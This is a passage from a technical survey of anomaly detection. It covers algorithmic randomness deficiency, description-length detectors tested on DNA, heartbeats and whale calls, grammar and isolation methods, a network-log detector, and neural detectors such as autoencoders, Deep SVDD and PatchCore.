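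For Levin tests, Ebtekar and colleagues show that randomness deficiency is universal, provided that P is computable and the possible observations can be written as strings of bits. If λ(x) is the score of any other Levin test in bits, then

δ(x) ≥ λ(x) − c

for every x, where c depends on the test but not on the observation. The proof uses the budget again. A program can list all Levin tests, and the ith one gets a weight of 2^−K(i given P). These weights add up to at most 1, so the weighted sum of all the tests is itself a Levin test. For every observation, the sum is at least as large as any one test multiplied by its weight. In bits, it falls short of that test by at most K(i given P), the length of the test's description. The weighted sum also equals 2^δ(x) up to a constant factor.

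Every detector that amounts to a Levin test, including any not yet invented, therefore exceeds the randomness deficiency δ by no more than a constant. That constant can be large. If a specialized detector takes 5,000 bits to describe, it could score 5,000 bits higher than δ on a particular instance without violating the theorem. The guarantee is therefore most useful when the data are long or the competing test is simple.

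*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* interprets the universal test as a likelihood ratio between P and a fixed alternative that favours simple outcomes by giving each x a weight of 2^−K(x). A deficiency of 10 bits means that x is about a thousand times more probable under this alternative than under P. If P were the alternative, every outcome would have a deficiency of about 0. An observation is therefore anomalous only relative to a model that assigns it a code longer than its shortest description.

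### Tracing an anomaly to its cause

An anomaly often sets off others. When a database slows down, the web pages that depend on it slow down too, and the operator wants to know where the trouble began. Ebtekar and colleagues show that randomness deficiency can be divided among causes. If X causes Y, then up to a constant

δ(x, y) = δ(x) + δ(y given x)

The first term measures how anomalous the cause x is, and the second measures how anomalously the mechanism that turns x into y has behaved. If the load on a server has a deficiency of 2 bits and the response time, given that load, has a deficiency of 15 bits, the pair has a deficiency of about 17 bits, most of which comes from whatever turns load into response time. With more variables, the joint deficiency is the sum of each variable's deficiency given its direct causes.

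The equation requires the mechanisms to be independent. Neither the way the load arises nor the particular load may contain information about how the server responds. Ebtekar and colleagues give a counterexample that works like a cipher. The mechanism compares the input bit by bit with a random key of d bits, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. If the input happens to be identical to the key, the output is all zeros. The input looks random by itself, and the mechanism did what it always does, so both terms are about 0. But the match between the input and the key is anomalous. It gives the pair a deficiency of about d bits, because anyone who knows the mechanism can describe both the input and the output in a few words.

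Wear in a machine is very unlikely to produce a match like this by chance, but an attacker who has studied a system chooses inputs based on how it will respond. The assumption is therefore safer for ordinary faults than for attacks.

If the mechanisms are independent and only one has behaved anomalously, no variable's deficiency can exceed that mechanism's term, up to a constant. The other terms are about 0, so the joint deficiency is about equal to the remaining term, and a single variable can't have a higher deficiency than all the variables together. Ebtekar and colleagues summarize this result as weak outliers not causing strong ones. They compare it with Leonid Levin's earlier law of randomness conservation, under which a mechanism with a short description can't add much deficiency to its input.

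A similar result holds for ordinary outlier scores based on p-values. If a continuous cause has a score of at least 5 bits, the chance that its effect reaches 15 bits is at most 2^(5−15), or about one in a thousand. This limit applies to the average over all such values of the cause, so a few of them may still produce extreme effects every time.

Under the theorem, a variable other than the root cause can still have the highest score when each variable is examined separately. In another example from Ebtekar and colleagues, X1 is drawn from a standard bell curve, X2 is twice X1 plus noise, and X3 is X1 minus X2 plus noise. Someone then forces X2 to 10 while X1 stays near 0. The main term of the deficiency is 0.72 times the squared distance from the mean, divided by the variance. The paper gives the variances of X2 and X3 as 3 and 2, apparently by mistake, because the equations imply 5 and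 3. With the corrected variances, X2 gets about 14 bits and X3 about 24, although X2 is the cause. The published variances give the same ranking. Given X1, however, X2 has a variance of only 1 and gets 72 bits. An operator should therefore compare each variable with its direct causes before deciding which one is the root cause.

Ebtekar and colleagues also ran a small experiment on a chain of four variables, where each variable was the previous one plus a random ten-digit number. They picked one variable at random and set all but one digit of its random number to zero, so that the variable repeated nearly all the digits of the one before it. For example, 0.4183920175 might be followed by 0.7183920175. Both values look normal by themselves. Using an ordinary compression algorithm in place of K, they found the altered variable in all 100 runs. The experiment shows that the idea can work, but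 they designed the fault so that the compressor would recognize it.

### Why an anomaly can't be ruled out

Because K can only be bounded from above, the deficiency can only be bounded from below. Finding a description of x 30 bits shorter than −log2 P(x) shows that the deficiency is at least about 30 bits, and no later discovery can lower that bound. Failing to find a short description shows nothing. A file compressor barely shortens the digits of π, for example, even though a short program can generate them. As Epstein points out in *All Sampling Methods Produce Outliers* (2013), no algorithm can compute any lower bound on K other than a constant. A detector can therefore confirm that an instance is anomalous relative to P but can never certify one as normal.

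Confirming an anomaly doesn't require K itself. Bloem and de Rooij (2018), in *A tutorial on MDL hypothesis testing for graph analysis*, explain that under P, any code fixed in advance has a probability of at most 2^−k of beating the ideal code by k bits or more. They apply this to cliques, groups in a network whose members are all linked to one another. Suppose a network links 1,000 people and P decides each possible link by a fair coin flip, so each pair takes 1 bit to record. A code that names the members of a 20-person clique can omit the 190 links between them, which saves 190 bits. Stating the clique's size takes about 10 bits and choosing its members about 138, so the net saving is 42 bits. The probability of such a saving under P is at most 2^−42. Naming a 15-person clique would take about 119 bits and save only 105, so the clique would be no evidence against P.

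An analyst may search through any number of cliques and report the best one without further correction, because the description's length already includes the bits needed to name the clique's members. Bloem and de Rooij warn that trying several models P does require a correction. They also caution that rejecting P doesn't prove that the pattern is meaningful. A code could compress the network better than P does simply because it stores all networks more efficiently, so they recommend using P's own code for everything except the pattern.

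### Finite classes and long samples

In a finite class of N members, unexpectedness U can't exceed log2 N, and at most a fraction 2^−u of the members can have a U of u or more. The second bound follows from counting alone, so it holds whether the process that produced the members was working or broken. U can therefore rank the members of a class, but it can't show that something is wrong with the source of the whole class.

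Suppose a printer makes a sheet of 100 stamps and prints the aeroplane upside down on every one. Within that class, n equals N, so "upside down" saves no bits and U is 0 for a stamp with no other unusual feature. An outside model P can reveal the fault. If P gives each stamp an independent probability of 2^−14 of being inverted, as in the earlier stamp example, the whole sheet has an ideal code length of 1,400 bits. The description "all inverted" takes only a few bits, so the deficiency is nearly 1,400, which is overwhelming evidence against P. But if someone had estimated P from the same sheet, the inversion would look normal again.

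Even a source that works perfectly will produce outliers if sampled long enough. With a threshold of 10 bits, a million records from P may give about a thousand false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm below about 1 in 1,000, the threshold must rise by log2 of the number of records, to 30 bits for a million.

*The Outlier Theorem Revisited* (Epstein, 2022) proves that high deficiencies are also unavoidable. If an algorithm uses randomness to produce 2^n different strings, then with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2^k), at least one of them has a deficiency greater than n − k − c, where c is a constant. For a million strings, n is about 20, so setting k = 3 gives a deficiency above 17 − c with a probability of more than 99.9 per cent. This holds even for an algorithm designed to produce only typical strings.

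The proof begins with a random set of strings that includes each string with probability M/N, where N is the sample size. The set's total probability under P is probably at most about 2M/N, but the chance that a sample of N strings contains none of its strings is below e^−M. A search program can find a set with both properties. Since the program is short and the set is improbable, every string in the set has a high deficiency, and the sample almost certainly contains one.

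The theorem covers algorithms, but a physical source such as the weather may be too complex to count as one. *On the Existence of Anomalies* (Epstein, 2023) extends the conclusion to such sources using the Independence Postulate, which is roughly the assumption that nobody can find certain mathematically defined sequences in the physical world. Epstein acknowledges that the postulate can't be proved, so the claim about nature is less secure than the theorem. For both kinds of source, the most anomalous record among a million is worth checking, but its score alone is weak evidence of a fault unless it is well above 20 bits.

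*Retrodicting Chaotic Systems* shows that one can describe each of the strongest outliers of a simple set by describing the set and giving the outlier's rank, which is a small number, so these outliers are simple. But a simple member need not be an outlier, so an instance with a high deficiency doesn't necessarily lie far from the others.

For example, if P is a smooth curve fitted to a company's salaries, a salary of exactly 50,000 euros has a high deficiency because it is much easier to describe than 51,387. Yet many employees may earn exactly 50,000, since employers like round numbers. The high deficiency is valid evidence against the smooth curve, which does not account for rounding, but it would be of little use to an auditor looking for fraud. Under a model that includes rounding, 50,000 would have a shorter ideal code and a lower deficiency.

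## Detectors that measure description length

No program can compute K, so a working detector has to measure description length with computable codes. It could encode an instance with a code built for normal data and raise an alarm when the result is long. Or it could search for the code that suits the instance best and raise an alarm when the result is short. These two methods often classify the same data differently.

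Høst-Madsen, Sabeti and Walton (2017), in *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality*, combine the two lengths. They call a sequence atypical if encoding it "in itself" takes fewer bits than encoding it with the best code for typical sequences. The atypicality score is the difference:

score = Ct(x) − Ca(x)

Ct is the length of the sequence x under the typical code, which is −log2 P(x) if P is the distribution of typical data. Ca is the length of x under its own code. Ca replaces K in the formula for randomness deficiency, so the score Ct − Ca is a lower bound on the deficiency, up to a constant.

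### Why the score needs both lengths

Suppose typical sequences come from a source that produces a 1 with probability 1/3. The typical code then uses log2 3, or about 1.58, bits for each 1 and about 0.58 bits for each 0. To encode a sequence in itself, Høst-Madsen and colleagues first use a simple universal code, which doesn't require knowing the source's probabilities. It encodes the number of ones in the sequence, then the sequence's position in a list of all sequences of the same length with that many ones. For 100 bits, the number of ones has 101 possible values, so encoding it takes 6.7 bits.

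The table gives both lengths for four sequences of 100 bits, before any cost for telling the decoder which code to use.

| Sequence | Typical code, Ct | Own code, Ca | Ct − Ca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, 33 ones | 91.5 | 94.6 | −3.1 |
| Irregular, 67 ones | 125.5 | 94.6 | 30.9 |
| All zeros | 58.5 | 6.7 | 51.8 |
| Alternating zeros and ones | 108.5 | 103.0 | 5.5 |

The first sequence is what the source normally produces, and a code fitted to it is no shorter than the typical code. The second is the same kind of sequence with zeros and ones swapped. Its own code is exactly as long as that of the first, so a detector that measures only how well a sequence compresses would find no difference. Høst-Madsen and colleagues use this case to criticize earlier detectors that compare entropy rates, the average number of bits per symbol that a compressor needs for old and new data. Very different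 sources can have the same entropy rate. The typical code reveals the swap because it uses 1.58 bits for each of the 67 ones.

The sequence of zeros causes the opposite problem because it has the shortest typical code in the table. A detector that flags only long typical codes would rate it the most normal of the four. If the coin were fair, the detector would rate all sequences of 100 flips the same.

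Another approach is to compress the new data together with a long sample of normal data and check how much the sample helps. Høst-Madsen and colleagues argue that, in theory, this should fail for random sequences, because one random sequence doesn't help describe another even if both come from the same source. They say it has succeeded in practice because real compressors approximate K poorly.

### The header

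The saving of 5.5 bits in the last row of the table is too small to mark the sequence as atypical. A decoder that receives only a stream of bits needs a signal to switch from the typical code to the other one. If about one sequence in 1,000 is atypical, this signal takes log2 1,000, or about 10 bits. If sequences vary in length, the encoder must also include the length, which takes about 13 bits for a sequence of 100 using a standard code for whole numbers. Subtracting these 23 bits leaves the swapped sequence with a score of about 8 and puts the alternating one well below zero.

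Høst-Madsen and colleagues argue that a detector should count the header's bits even though nothing is transmitted. Without them, encoding a sequence in itself becomes far too easy, just as a complicated enough model fits any data. They prove this for a detector that searches an infinite sequence of fair coin flips for atypical stretches. Each flip belongs to infinitely many stretches. If the detector leaves out the bits needed to state a stretch's length, every flip belongs to some atypical stretch with probability 1, however many bits the signal takes. If it counts them, the probability is small and roughly halves with each extra bit in the signal.

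The header also lets the detector compare short stretches with long ones. For a fair coin, the approximate rule is that a stretch of l flips is atypical if

l × D > τ + 1.5 log2 l

where D is the number of bits per flip that its own proportion of heads saves, and τ is the cost of the signal. With τ = 10, a stretch of 100 flips needs at least 76 heads (or 76 tails), while a stretch of 10,000 needs only about 53.2 per cent. A detector with a fixed window can't weigh a short, very unusual stretch against a long, slightly unusual one. Høst-Madsen and colleagues used 40,000 real coin tosses as typical data in one of their tests, and 20,217 of these were heads. The surplus of 217 saves only about 3.4 bits, far less than the header takes, so the tosses count as typical.

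The typical source can still produce an atypical sequence by chance. Høst-Madsen and colleagues call such a sequence intrinsically atypical, and one from another source extrinsically atypical. For 100 fair flips with τ = 10, they show that the probability of an intrinsically atypical sequence is at most about two in a million. They also show that searching a larger family of models hardly raises this probability for long sequences, provided the models have a limited number of internal states.

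They don't regard intrinsically atypical sequences as false alarms. A casino will want to look into a gambler's long winning streak whether or not there was fraud. This is reasonable for a casino, but a hospital that has to examine every flagged patient will care a great deal whether an atypical result has an underlying cause or arose by chance, and the score can't distinguish the two. They also argue that an anomaly leaving no compressible structure in the data is undetectable in principle. That holds for an ideal code, but a practical code can miss structure that another code would find, as the counting code did with the alternating sequence.

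### Codes that learn from the data

To detect alternation, the code has to predict each bit from the ones before it. Høst-Madsen and colleagues use context-tree weighting, an algorithm that counts how often a 1 has followed each recent pattern of bits. It keeps counts for patterns of several lengths and averages their predictions, giving more weight to lengths that have predicted well. It soon learns that the 0s and 1s in the alternating sequence take turns, and the whole sequence then takes roughly 10 bits plus the header.

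The Lempel-Ziv method, which many file compressors use, would be simpler. It replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones, and in the long run it compresses as well as possible. But Høst-Madsen and colleagues point out that its excess length per symbol shrinks only in proportion to 1/log l, where l is the length of the sequence. Halving the excess therefore means squaring the length, for example from 1,000 symbols to a million. Anomalies are often short, so they may end before the compressor has learned their pattern.

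The typical code poses the reverse problem, because it must not learn from the data under test. Høst-Madsen and colleagues trained a code on a source that mostly repeated the pattern 101, then tested it on one that mostly repeated 100. When the typical code was allowed to keep learning, it learned the new pattern so quickly that the difference between the two code lengths nearly vanished, even though the change was easy to see. They therefore freeze the typical code after training. A frozen code handles patterns that never occurred in the training data by relying on shorter patterns that did.

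The tree can also use too much memory. If the typical data are completely random, every pattern eventually occurs, and a tree that covers patterns of up to 20 bits fills with about two million nodes. Their counts are unnecessary, since such data are best described as a series of coin flips.

Measurements such as temperatures are real numbers, which have endless decimals and so no finite code. In *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality for Real-Valued Data*, Sabeti and Høst-Madsen (2019) therefore imagine rounding every number to the same large number of digits. The extra digits add the same length to both codes, so they cancel out in the score. There is no universal code for real numbers, so they try several families of signal models and encode each reading using parameters estimated from the earlier ones.

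They give the example of noise with the usual mean and variance but with correlation between successive readings. No single reading looks odd, so a detector that checks readings one at a time would miss the change. If the correlation between neighbouring readings is 0.9, predicting each reading from the one before removes 81 per cent of the variance. This saves about 1.2 bits per reading, so the total saving should exceed the length of the header within a few dozen readings.

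However, early estimates can be badly wrong. If the first reading is close to zero, a code that estimates the variance from it will need an enormous number of bits to encode an ordinary second reading. Sabeti and Høst-Madsen correct for this by treating each estimate as uncertain. For example, when they estimate an unknown mean from n readings with variance σ², they predict the next reading with variance σ² + σ²/n instead of σ².

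### Tests on heartbeats, DNA and whale calls

Høst-Madsen and colleagues tested the detector by inserting other data into their 40,000 coin tosses. One insertion was a string of bits made from a book, with a 1 wherever a word was longer than the word before it. Another came from RANDU, a once popular random number generator with known flaws. The detector found both. The bits from the book were not random, perhaps because words can't keep getting longer.

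They also ran two tests in which they inserted about 2,000 bases of foreign DNA into about 20,000 bases of human DNA. The foreign DNA came from a pneumonia bacterium in one test and from HIV in the other. They trained the typical code on other human DNA and found the inserted fragments. But their software was too slow to search for stretches longer than a few hundred symbols, so they cut out the middle of each insertion. The search is slow because an atypical stretch can begin anywhere and have any length, and each starting point needs a new context tree.

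For heart monitoring, Høst-Madsen and colleagues recorded only whether the heart rate rose or fell from one beat to the next. They trained the typical code on normal rhythms and applied it to a recording with supraventricular arrhythmia, an abnormal rhythm that starts above the heart's lower chambers. The detector located the abnormal segment. Like the DNA tests, this was a demonstration on selected examples, and they report no detection or false alarm rates.

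Sabeti and Høst-Madsen later tested the version for real numbers on a 24-hour Holter recording of a patient's heart. The recording came from a database of people without serious rhythm disorders, but medical annotations marked two segments with abnormal beats. The atypicality detector found both. They also ran Variable Threshold Page, a method for finding brief signals in noise, and PELT, which looks for points where the statistics of a series change, and each found only one of the segments. A difference of one segment is weak evidence that atypicality works better in general.

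In their larger test, Sabeti and Høst-Madsen looked for the calls of fin and sei whales in recordings made by an underwater microphone off Oahu, Hawaii, between February 2007 and October 2008. A person had marked the calls on six randomly chosen days by inspecting plots of the sound's frequencies. For the typical code, they predicted each sample of background noise from the ten before it, and re-estimated the prediction formula every five minutes because the noise changed with the weather. Any whale calls in those five minutes also influenced the estimate. They accepted this because the calls were rare and short, but warn that it would not be safe for data in general.

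To save time, they first compared the code lengths of separate blocks, then searched every stretch around the promising ones. A call that straddles two blocks may leave too little in either one to offset the length of the header. They compensated by encoding each block twice in a row. This produces false candidates, because an exact repetition is itself a strong pattern, but the second search removed them. They plotted precision (the share of detections that were correct) against recall (the share of marked calls found) for their method and for Variable Threshold Page, but gave no summary figures.

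Sabeti and Høst-Madsen acknowledge that the atypicality score also can't find a single anomalous sample, because a new model needs several samples to fit. The score can also miss a small defect in a large object. Suppose the typical code for faces needs 50,000 bits for a photograph of a face without an eyebrow, while a general code needs 80,000. The missing eyebrow might add 200 bits to the typical code's length, but the score would still be about −30,000, because the general code has to reproduce the whole face. The remedy, which Bloem and de Rooij recommend for networks, is to keep the typical code for everything except the pattern. But someone then has to supply a language for patterns in which "no eyebrow" has a short description.

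### Records that the normal code describes at length

For categorical records, such as forms with a fixed set of possible answers, the normal code can be a table of common combinations. Høst-Madsen and colleagues mention two detectors for such data, by Smets and Vreeken (2011) and Akoglu and colleagues (2012), that use a record's code length to measure how unlikely it is.

Suppose a garage records each vehicle's fuel, body and gearbox. The code table might look like this:

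| Entry | Share of codewords used | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel, van, manual | 1/2 | 1 |
| Petrol, car, manual | 1/4 | 2 |
| Electric, car, automatic | 1/8 | 3 |
| Each of the seven values alone | 1/64 | 6 |

An ordinary diesel van takes 1 bit to encode. An electric van with a manual gearbox takes 18 bits, because it matches none of the combinations and the encoder has to write its three values separately. The individual values have long codewords because the encoder seldom uses them outside a combination. Vans and manual gearboxes are common in this garage, and electric vehicles aren't especially rare. The record is anomalous because of how it combines them, and the encoding shows the user that no common combination fits.

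A code table that measures only the encoded length of each record will miss anomalies that are too regular. If a software fault copies the same diesel van record 500 times, each copy still takes 1 bit and looks normal. The batch takes 500 bits under the table, but describing it as "the same record 500 times" takes perhaps 20, and the difference between the two lengths would reveal the fault.

In *Time series anomaly discovery with grammar-based compression*, Senin, Lin and colleagues (2015) also look for what the normal code can't shorten, but they learn that code from the series under test. Their method first turns a series of measurements into words. It slides a window along the series, rescales each window's values to the same mean and spread, cuts the window into equal segments, and replaces each segment's average with a letter. If several windows in a row give the same word, it keeps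 only the first. The remaining words can represent stretches of different lengths, so the user doesn't have to know how long an anomaly will last.

Next, a compression algorithm called Sequitur reads the words from left to right. Whenever a pair of symbols occurs more than once, it replaces the pair with a new symbol and records the replacement as a rule. Senin and colleagues illustrate this with the words

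abc abc cba xxx abc abc cba

In the series "abc abc cba xxx abc abc cba", one rule, R1, can stand for "abc abc", and another, R2, for "R1 cba". The series then shrinks to "R2 xxx R2". Each "abc" lies within two rules, each "cba" within one, and "xxx" within none. The detector counts the rules that cover each point of the series and reports the points with the lowest counts. Compression and counting each take time proportional to the length of the series.

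Senin and colleagues identify anomalies with algorithmic randomness, the failure to compress, whereas Høst-Madsen and colleagues identify them with the ability to compress in a new way. By either definition, a strange heartbeat in a regular series is an anomaly, because it is hard to describe using the other heartbeats. The definitions give different results when the normal data are noise, because a grammar can learn nothing from the noise, and a regular signal within it may be the only part the grammar can compress. Repeated faults are also hard to detect with a grammar, because Sequitur can make a rule for a fault that occurs twice, which raises the count at both places.

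The counts can be too coarse for ranking anomalies, so Senin and colleagues developed a second method, RRA. It uses the grammar to select unusual stretches, then measures how far each is from the most similar stretch elsewhere in the series. On 14 series, RRA needed 49 to 98 per cent fewer distance calculations than HOTSAX, an established algorithm that searches for the stretch of a given length that is furthest from its nearest match. For a year of electricity use at a Dutch research facility, RRA needed 328,000 calculations, compared with about 6.2 million for HOTSAX. The three stretches that RRA ranked highest were all weeks interrupted by public holidays.

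These figures measure speed. To check quality, Senin and colleagues measured how much of HOTSAX's top result RRA also covered, which ranged from 62 to 100 per cent. This overlap shows agreement with another algorithm, not necessarily success at finding real faults. A test on GPS data came closer to measuring that success. The data covered one week of commuting by car and bicycle, including a deliberate detour. The rule counts fell to zero at the detour, but RRA missed it and ranked first a stretch with partial GPS signal loss.

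The user still has to choose the window length, the number of segments and the number of letters. Senin and colleagues tried many combinations of these settings on a heart recording with one known anomaly. The rule counts found the anomaly with 1,460 combinations, and RRA found it with 7,100. Poor settings can hide regularities in the measurements, and noise can turn similar stretches into different words. Senin and colleagues warn that the rule counts may fail in these cases, or on any series with little regularity.

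### Isolating a record in a table

The code table and the grammar both encode an entire instance. An isolation forest comes closer to a distinguishing description, because it measures only how easily a record can be separated from the others. The program picks a random column of the data and cuts it at a random value between the smallest and the largest. It keeps the records on the same side as the one under test and repeats the process until that record is alone. It averages the number of cuts over many random trees, and a low average indicates an anomaly.

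Suppose a table lists 1,000 payments, all below 100 euros except one of 1,000 euros. If the program cuts this column first, the cut has about a 90 per cent chance of falling between 100 and 1,000 euros and isolating the large payment. Separating all 1,000 payments takes, on average, about ten or more cuts per payment, because each cut gives at most one bit of information for identifying a payment.

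The number of cuts resembles a description length, but it doesn't measure the length of the shortest description. Suppose a table has a million records and 1,000 columns, and one record is extreme in a single column. Naming that column takes about 10 bits, compared with 20 for identifying the record by its number, so Dessalles's formula gives an unexpectedness of nearly 10. An isolation forest chooses its columns at random. It would need around 27 cuts to isolate an ordinary record, and the chance that any of them uses the right column is only about 3 per cent, so the record would look ordinary in nearly all the trees. Searching for the most informative column would correct this, but it would take longer.

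### Simplicity Theory on network traffic

*Anomaly Detection on Log Files Based on Simplicity Theory* (Badias Simó and Casoni, 2020), a student project at the University of Amsterdam, applied Dessalles's definition of unexpectedness directly. The program reads a log of network packets and calculates generation complexity minus description complexity for four features of each packet: source address, destination address, length and a summary of its content. It does this separately for each communication protocol, adds up the four results, and raises an alert if the total reaches a threshold the user has set.

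To measure generation complexity, the program ranks the values of a feature by how often they occurred in training and places them in a binary tree, with the most common value at the top. A value's complexity is its depth in the tree, so the thousandth most common address takes 9 bits. For description complexity, the program can use either the same tree or a list of recent packets, where it counts the bits needed to encode how far back the value last appeared. It uses the shorter option and adds 1 bit to indicate its choice.

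This design mainly detects rare values that repeat. When the thousandth most common address appears after a long absence, generating it takes 9 bits and describing it takes 10, so its unexpectedness is −1. If it appears again three packets later, describing it takes only 2 bits plus the extra 1, so its unexpectedness rises to 6. The Bulgarian lottery draw was surprising for the same reason. In a network, such repetition could be a sign of an attack that floods a computer with packets. The program also raises an alert whenever it sees a value that never occurred in training, because it treats that value as infinitely hard to generate.

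Badias Simó and Casoni used a standard set of simulated network traffic from 1999. They trained the program on two weeks without attacks and tested it on a later week that contained many. On average, it detected 96.4 per cent of the attacks, and 80.6 per cent of its alerts were correct. They counted an attack as detected if any alert occurred during it, and an alert as correct if it occurred during any attack, so an alert about an unrelated packet could count as a success. One flood of packets produced 55,050 alerts in a single minute, so a few attacks of this kind could largely determine the percentage of correct alerts.

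The timing of the alerts offers some further support. On the Monday of the test week, the program raised no alerts before the first attack at 08:18, and hardly any during several long periods without attacks. But it also raised alerts for harmless new addresses, which were common in the test week. Badias Simó and Casoni don't separate alerts caused by new values from those caused by repetition, so it's unclear how much the complexity formula contributed beyond a simple rule that flags anything new.

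They compare their program with earlier detectors, including one based on a neural network. Those detectors found about 90 to 94 per cent of attacks with 1 to 3 per cent false positives, but these figures may not be comparable with the program's. A false positive rate usually means the share of normal records that a detector flags, whereas they report the share of alerts that were wrong. When most traffic is normal, a detector that flags only 1 per cent of normal records can still produce more false alerts than correct ones.

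Adding up the features separately also limits what the log program can find, because it can't describe a combination of features, as Houzé and colleagues' smart-home program can with its chains of filters. If two computers that are both busy every day contact each other for the first time, the log program raises no alert, because each address is ordinary by itself.

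## The neural view of anomalies

Badias Simó and Casoni could add pairs of computers to their list of features, but the next attack might show only in the timing of three machines. For images, nobody would know how to start such a list. Every sound hazelnut has its own pattern of ridges and spots. An inspector can see at once that a hazelnut is cracked, but couldn't write down which patterns are normal.

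The best argument for neural detectors is that a network can learn such regularities from examples. A factory has plenty of sound parts to photograph, but Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, call it "costly and complicated" to specify every defect one should expect. A network can also exploit resemblances that nobody has described, whereas a grammar can only shorten sequences that repeat exactly. Which inputs count as anomalies depends on how the network computes its score.

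### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder e turns an instance x into a short list of numbers, and the decoder d tries to rebuild x from that list. Training adjusts both networks to make the average error on normal instances as small as possible. The score of a new instance is its own error, the sum of squared differences over all pixels:

score = ||x − d(e(x))||²

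The list is too short to hold every pixel, so the networks must rely on what normal instances have in common. The method assumes that an anomaly is something the decoder can't rebuild from these shared features. The user needs only normal examples, but must choose the list's length. If it is too long, the networks can copy any image, including its defects. If it is too short, they blur normal detail too, and normal instances get high scores.

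Adding up the squared errors makes small defects hard to find. An image with 100 pixels each wrong by 10 shades of grey scores 10,000, the same as an image with 10,000 pixels each wrong by 1. A standard network could therefore overlook Dessalles's erased eyebrow. A detector can avoid the problem by scoring each location separately.

INP-Former (Luo et al., 2025) detects anomalies by rebuilding an image's learned features instead of its pixels. A pretrained vision network first converts each part of the image into a list of features. INP-Former then condenses the features of the whole image into six prototypes that summarize its normal content, and a decoder uses them to rebuild the features. The anomaly score is high wherever the rebuilt features differ from the originals. Because the prototypes come from the test image, the method relies on most of that image being normal.

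### Probability under a learned model

A generative model assigns a probability p(x) to every possible instance. Training adjusts the model to make the normal examples as probable as possible, which is the same as making their average code length as short as possible. The score is the code length of the new instance:

score = −log2 p(x)

Some of these models predict the parts of an instance one after another, so the code lengths of the parts add up. Suppose such a model has learned that computer A sends one connection in eight and that computer B receives one in four, but rarely from A. Naming A as the source takes 3 bits. If the model gives B a probability of 1/1,024 when A is the source, naming B takes another 10 bits, for a total of 13. A program that scored the two addresses separately would get 3 + 2 = 5 bits. The model can therefore detect the pair that the log program missed, even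 though no one programmed it to monitor pairs.

This family of detectors learns a probability distribution from normal data alone and assumes that anomalies are improbable under it. However, the learned distribution can be misleading. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) reports that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles may assign higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs.

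### Distance from a centre

Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description) uses a network φ that maps each instance to a point in a space of learned features. Training pulls the normal instances x1 to xm towards a fixed centre c by minimizing

(1/m) × sum of ||φ(xi) − c||² + (λ/2) × sum of the squared weights

The second term keeps the network's weights small, and λ sets how much that term counts. The score of a new instance is its squared distance from the centre, ||φ(x) − c||². *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes training an autoencoder on the normal data, averaging the encoder's outputs to get the centre c, and then discarding the decoder.

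A network that maps every input to c would make the first term zero but would also give every anomaly a score of zero. According to *TACTIC for Navigating the Unknown* (2026), preventing this collapse often requires restricting the network's architecture.

Deep SVDD assumes that normal instances share features that let the network map them close to a centre, and that anomalies lack these features and end up further away. But the objective doesn't make the network respond to any particular feature that all normal instances share. If every face in the training data has two eyebrows, the network can map all the faces close to the centre without using the eyebrows.

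If the training data may contain some anomalies, the user can choose a version with a soft boundary. *One-Class Classification* (2021) gives its objective, which replaces the average distance with

r² + (1/(νm)) × sum of max(0, ||φ(xi) − c||² − r²)

Training now fits a small sphere of radius r and penalizes only the instances outside it. The setting ν caps the fraction of training instances that may count as outliers, so the user has to guess in advance how contaminated the data are.

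### Distance from the nearest stored patch

PatchCore, Roth and colleagues' detector, uses a network already trained to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and doesn't train it further on the normal data. PatchCore runs every normal image through this network and takes features from the middle layers, because the last layers are too specialized in ImageNet's categories and preserve too little information about location. It averages the features over small neighbourhoods and stores the result for each patch in a memory bank.

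The bank soon becomes too large to search quickly. PatchCore shrinks it by repeatedly picking the patch furthest from all those already picked, which preserves unusual but normal patches. Roth and colleagues found that keeping 1 per cent of the patches hardly reduced accuracy.

To score a test image, PatchCore finds the distance from each of its patches a to the nearest stored patch b, and takes the largest of these distances:

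score = max over a of (min over b of ||a − b||)

It then weights the score more heavily if the nearest stored patch is isolated in the bank, because resembling a rare patch is weaker evidence of being normal.

Scoring an image by its largest patch distance makes small defects visible. Suppose an image has 784 patches, each about 1 unit from its nearest stored patch, and a scratch moves one of them to a distance of 6. The average distance rises only from 1 to about 1.006, while the maximum rises from 1 to 6. But taking the maximum also raises the scores of normal images, since one of their many patches may be unusual by chance. Setting the threshold from the maxima of other normal images accounts for this.

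PatchCore assumes that an anomaly contains at least one patch unlike any patch in the normal images. It compares each patch with the whole bank, regardless of position, so the parts don't have to be aligned in the photographs. But a normal patch in the wrong place may get a low anomaly score. Bare skin where an eyebrow should be could closely match a stored patch of forehead, although averaging over neighbourhoods adds some context. The user needs normal images and a pretrained network whose features respond to the defect. Roth and colleagues name the second requirement as the method's main limitation.

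### Training with sample outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues suggested also showing the network examples of what isn't normal, taken from another large dataset. They called this outlier exposure and reported that it helped detectors recognize kinds of anomalies that were not among the examples.

*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) applies the idea to Deep SVDD with a method called hypersphere classification. With the centre at zero, it treats exp(−||φ(x)||²) as the probability that x is normal. A normal training instance adds ||φ(x)||² to the quantity that training minimizes, as in Deep SVDD. An outlier adds

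−ln(1 − exp(−||φ(x)||²))

This is about 2.35 for an outlier at a squared distance of 0.1 from the centre, but only 0.05 for one at a squared distance of 3, so training pushes outliers away. It also prevents the collapse, because an outlier exactly at the centre would make the sum infinite.

The method assumes that real anomalies differ from normal data in much the same ways as the examples do. It therefore requires some prior knowledge of anomalies, or at least a collection of stand-ins for them. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) classifies industrial detectors by the data they need for training. PatchCore needs only normal images, DRAEM also needs a collection of textures, and DevNet needs labelled defects.

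Even with real anomalies to learn from, the best detector depends on the dataset. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares 17 detectors, and six of its datasets each had a different top scorer. One of these, GANomaly, scored best on the fraud data and worst on two of the other five datasets.

### Detectors built on pretrained models

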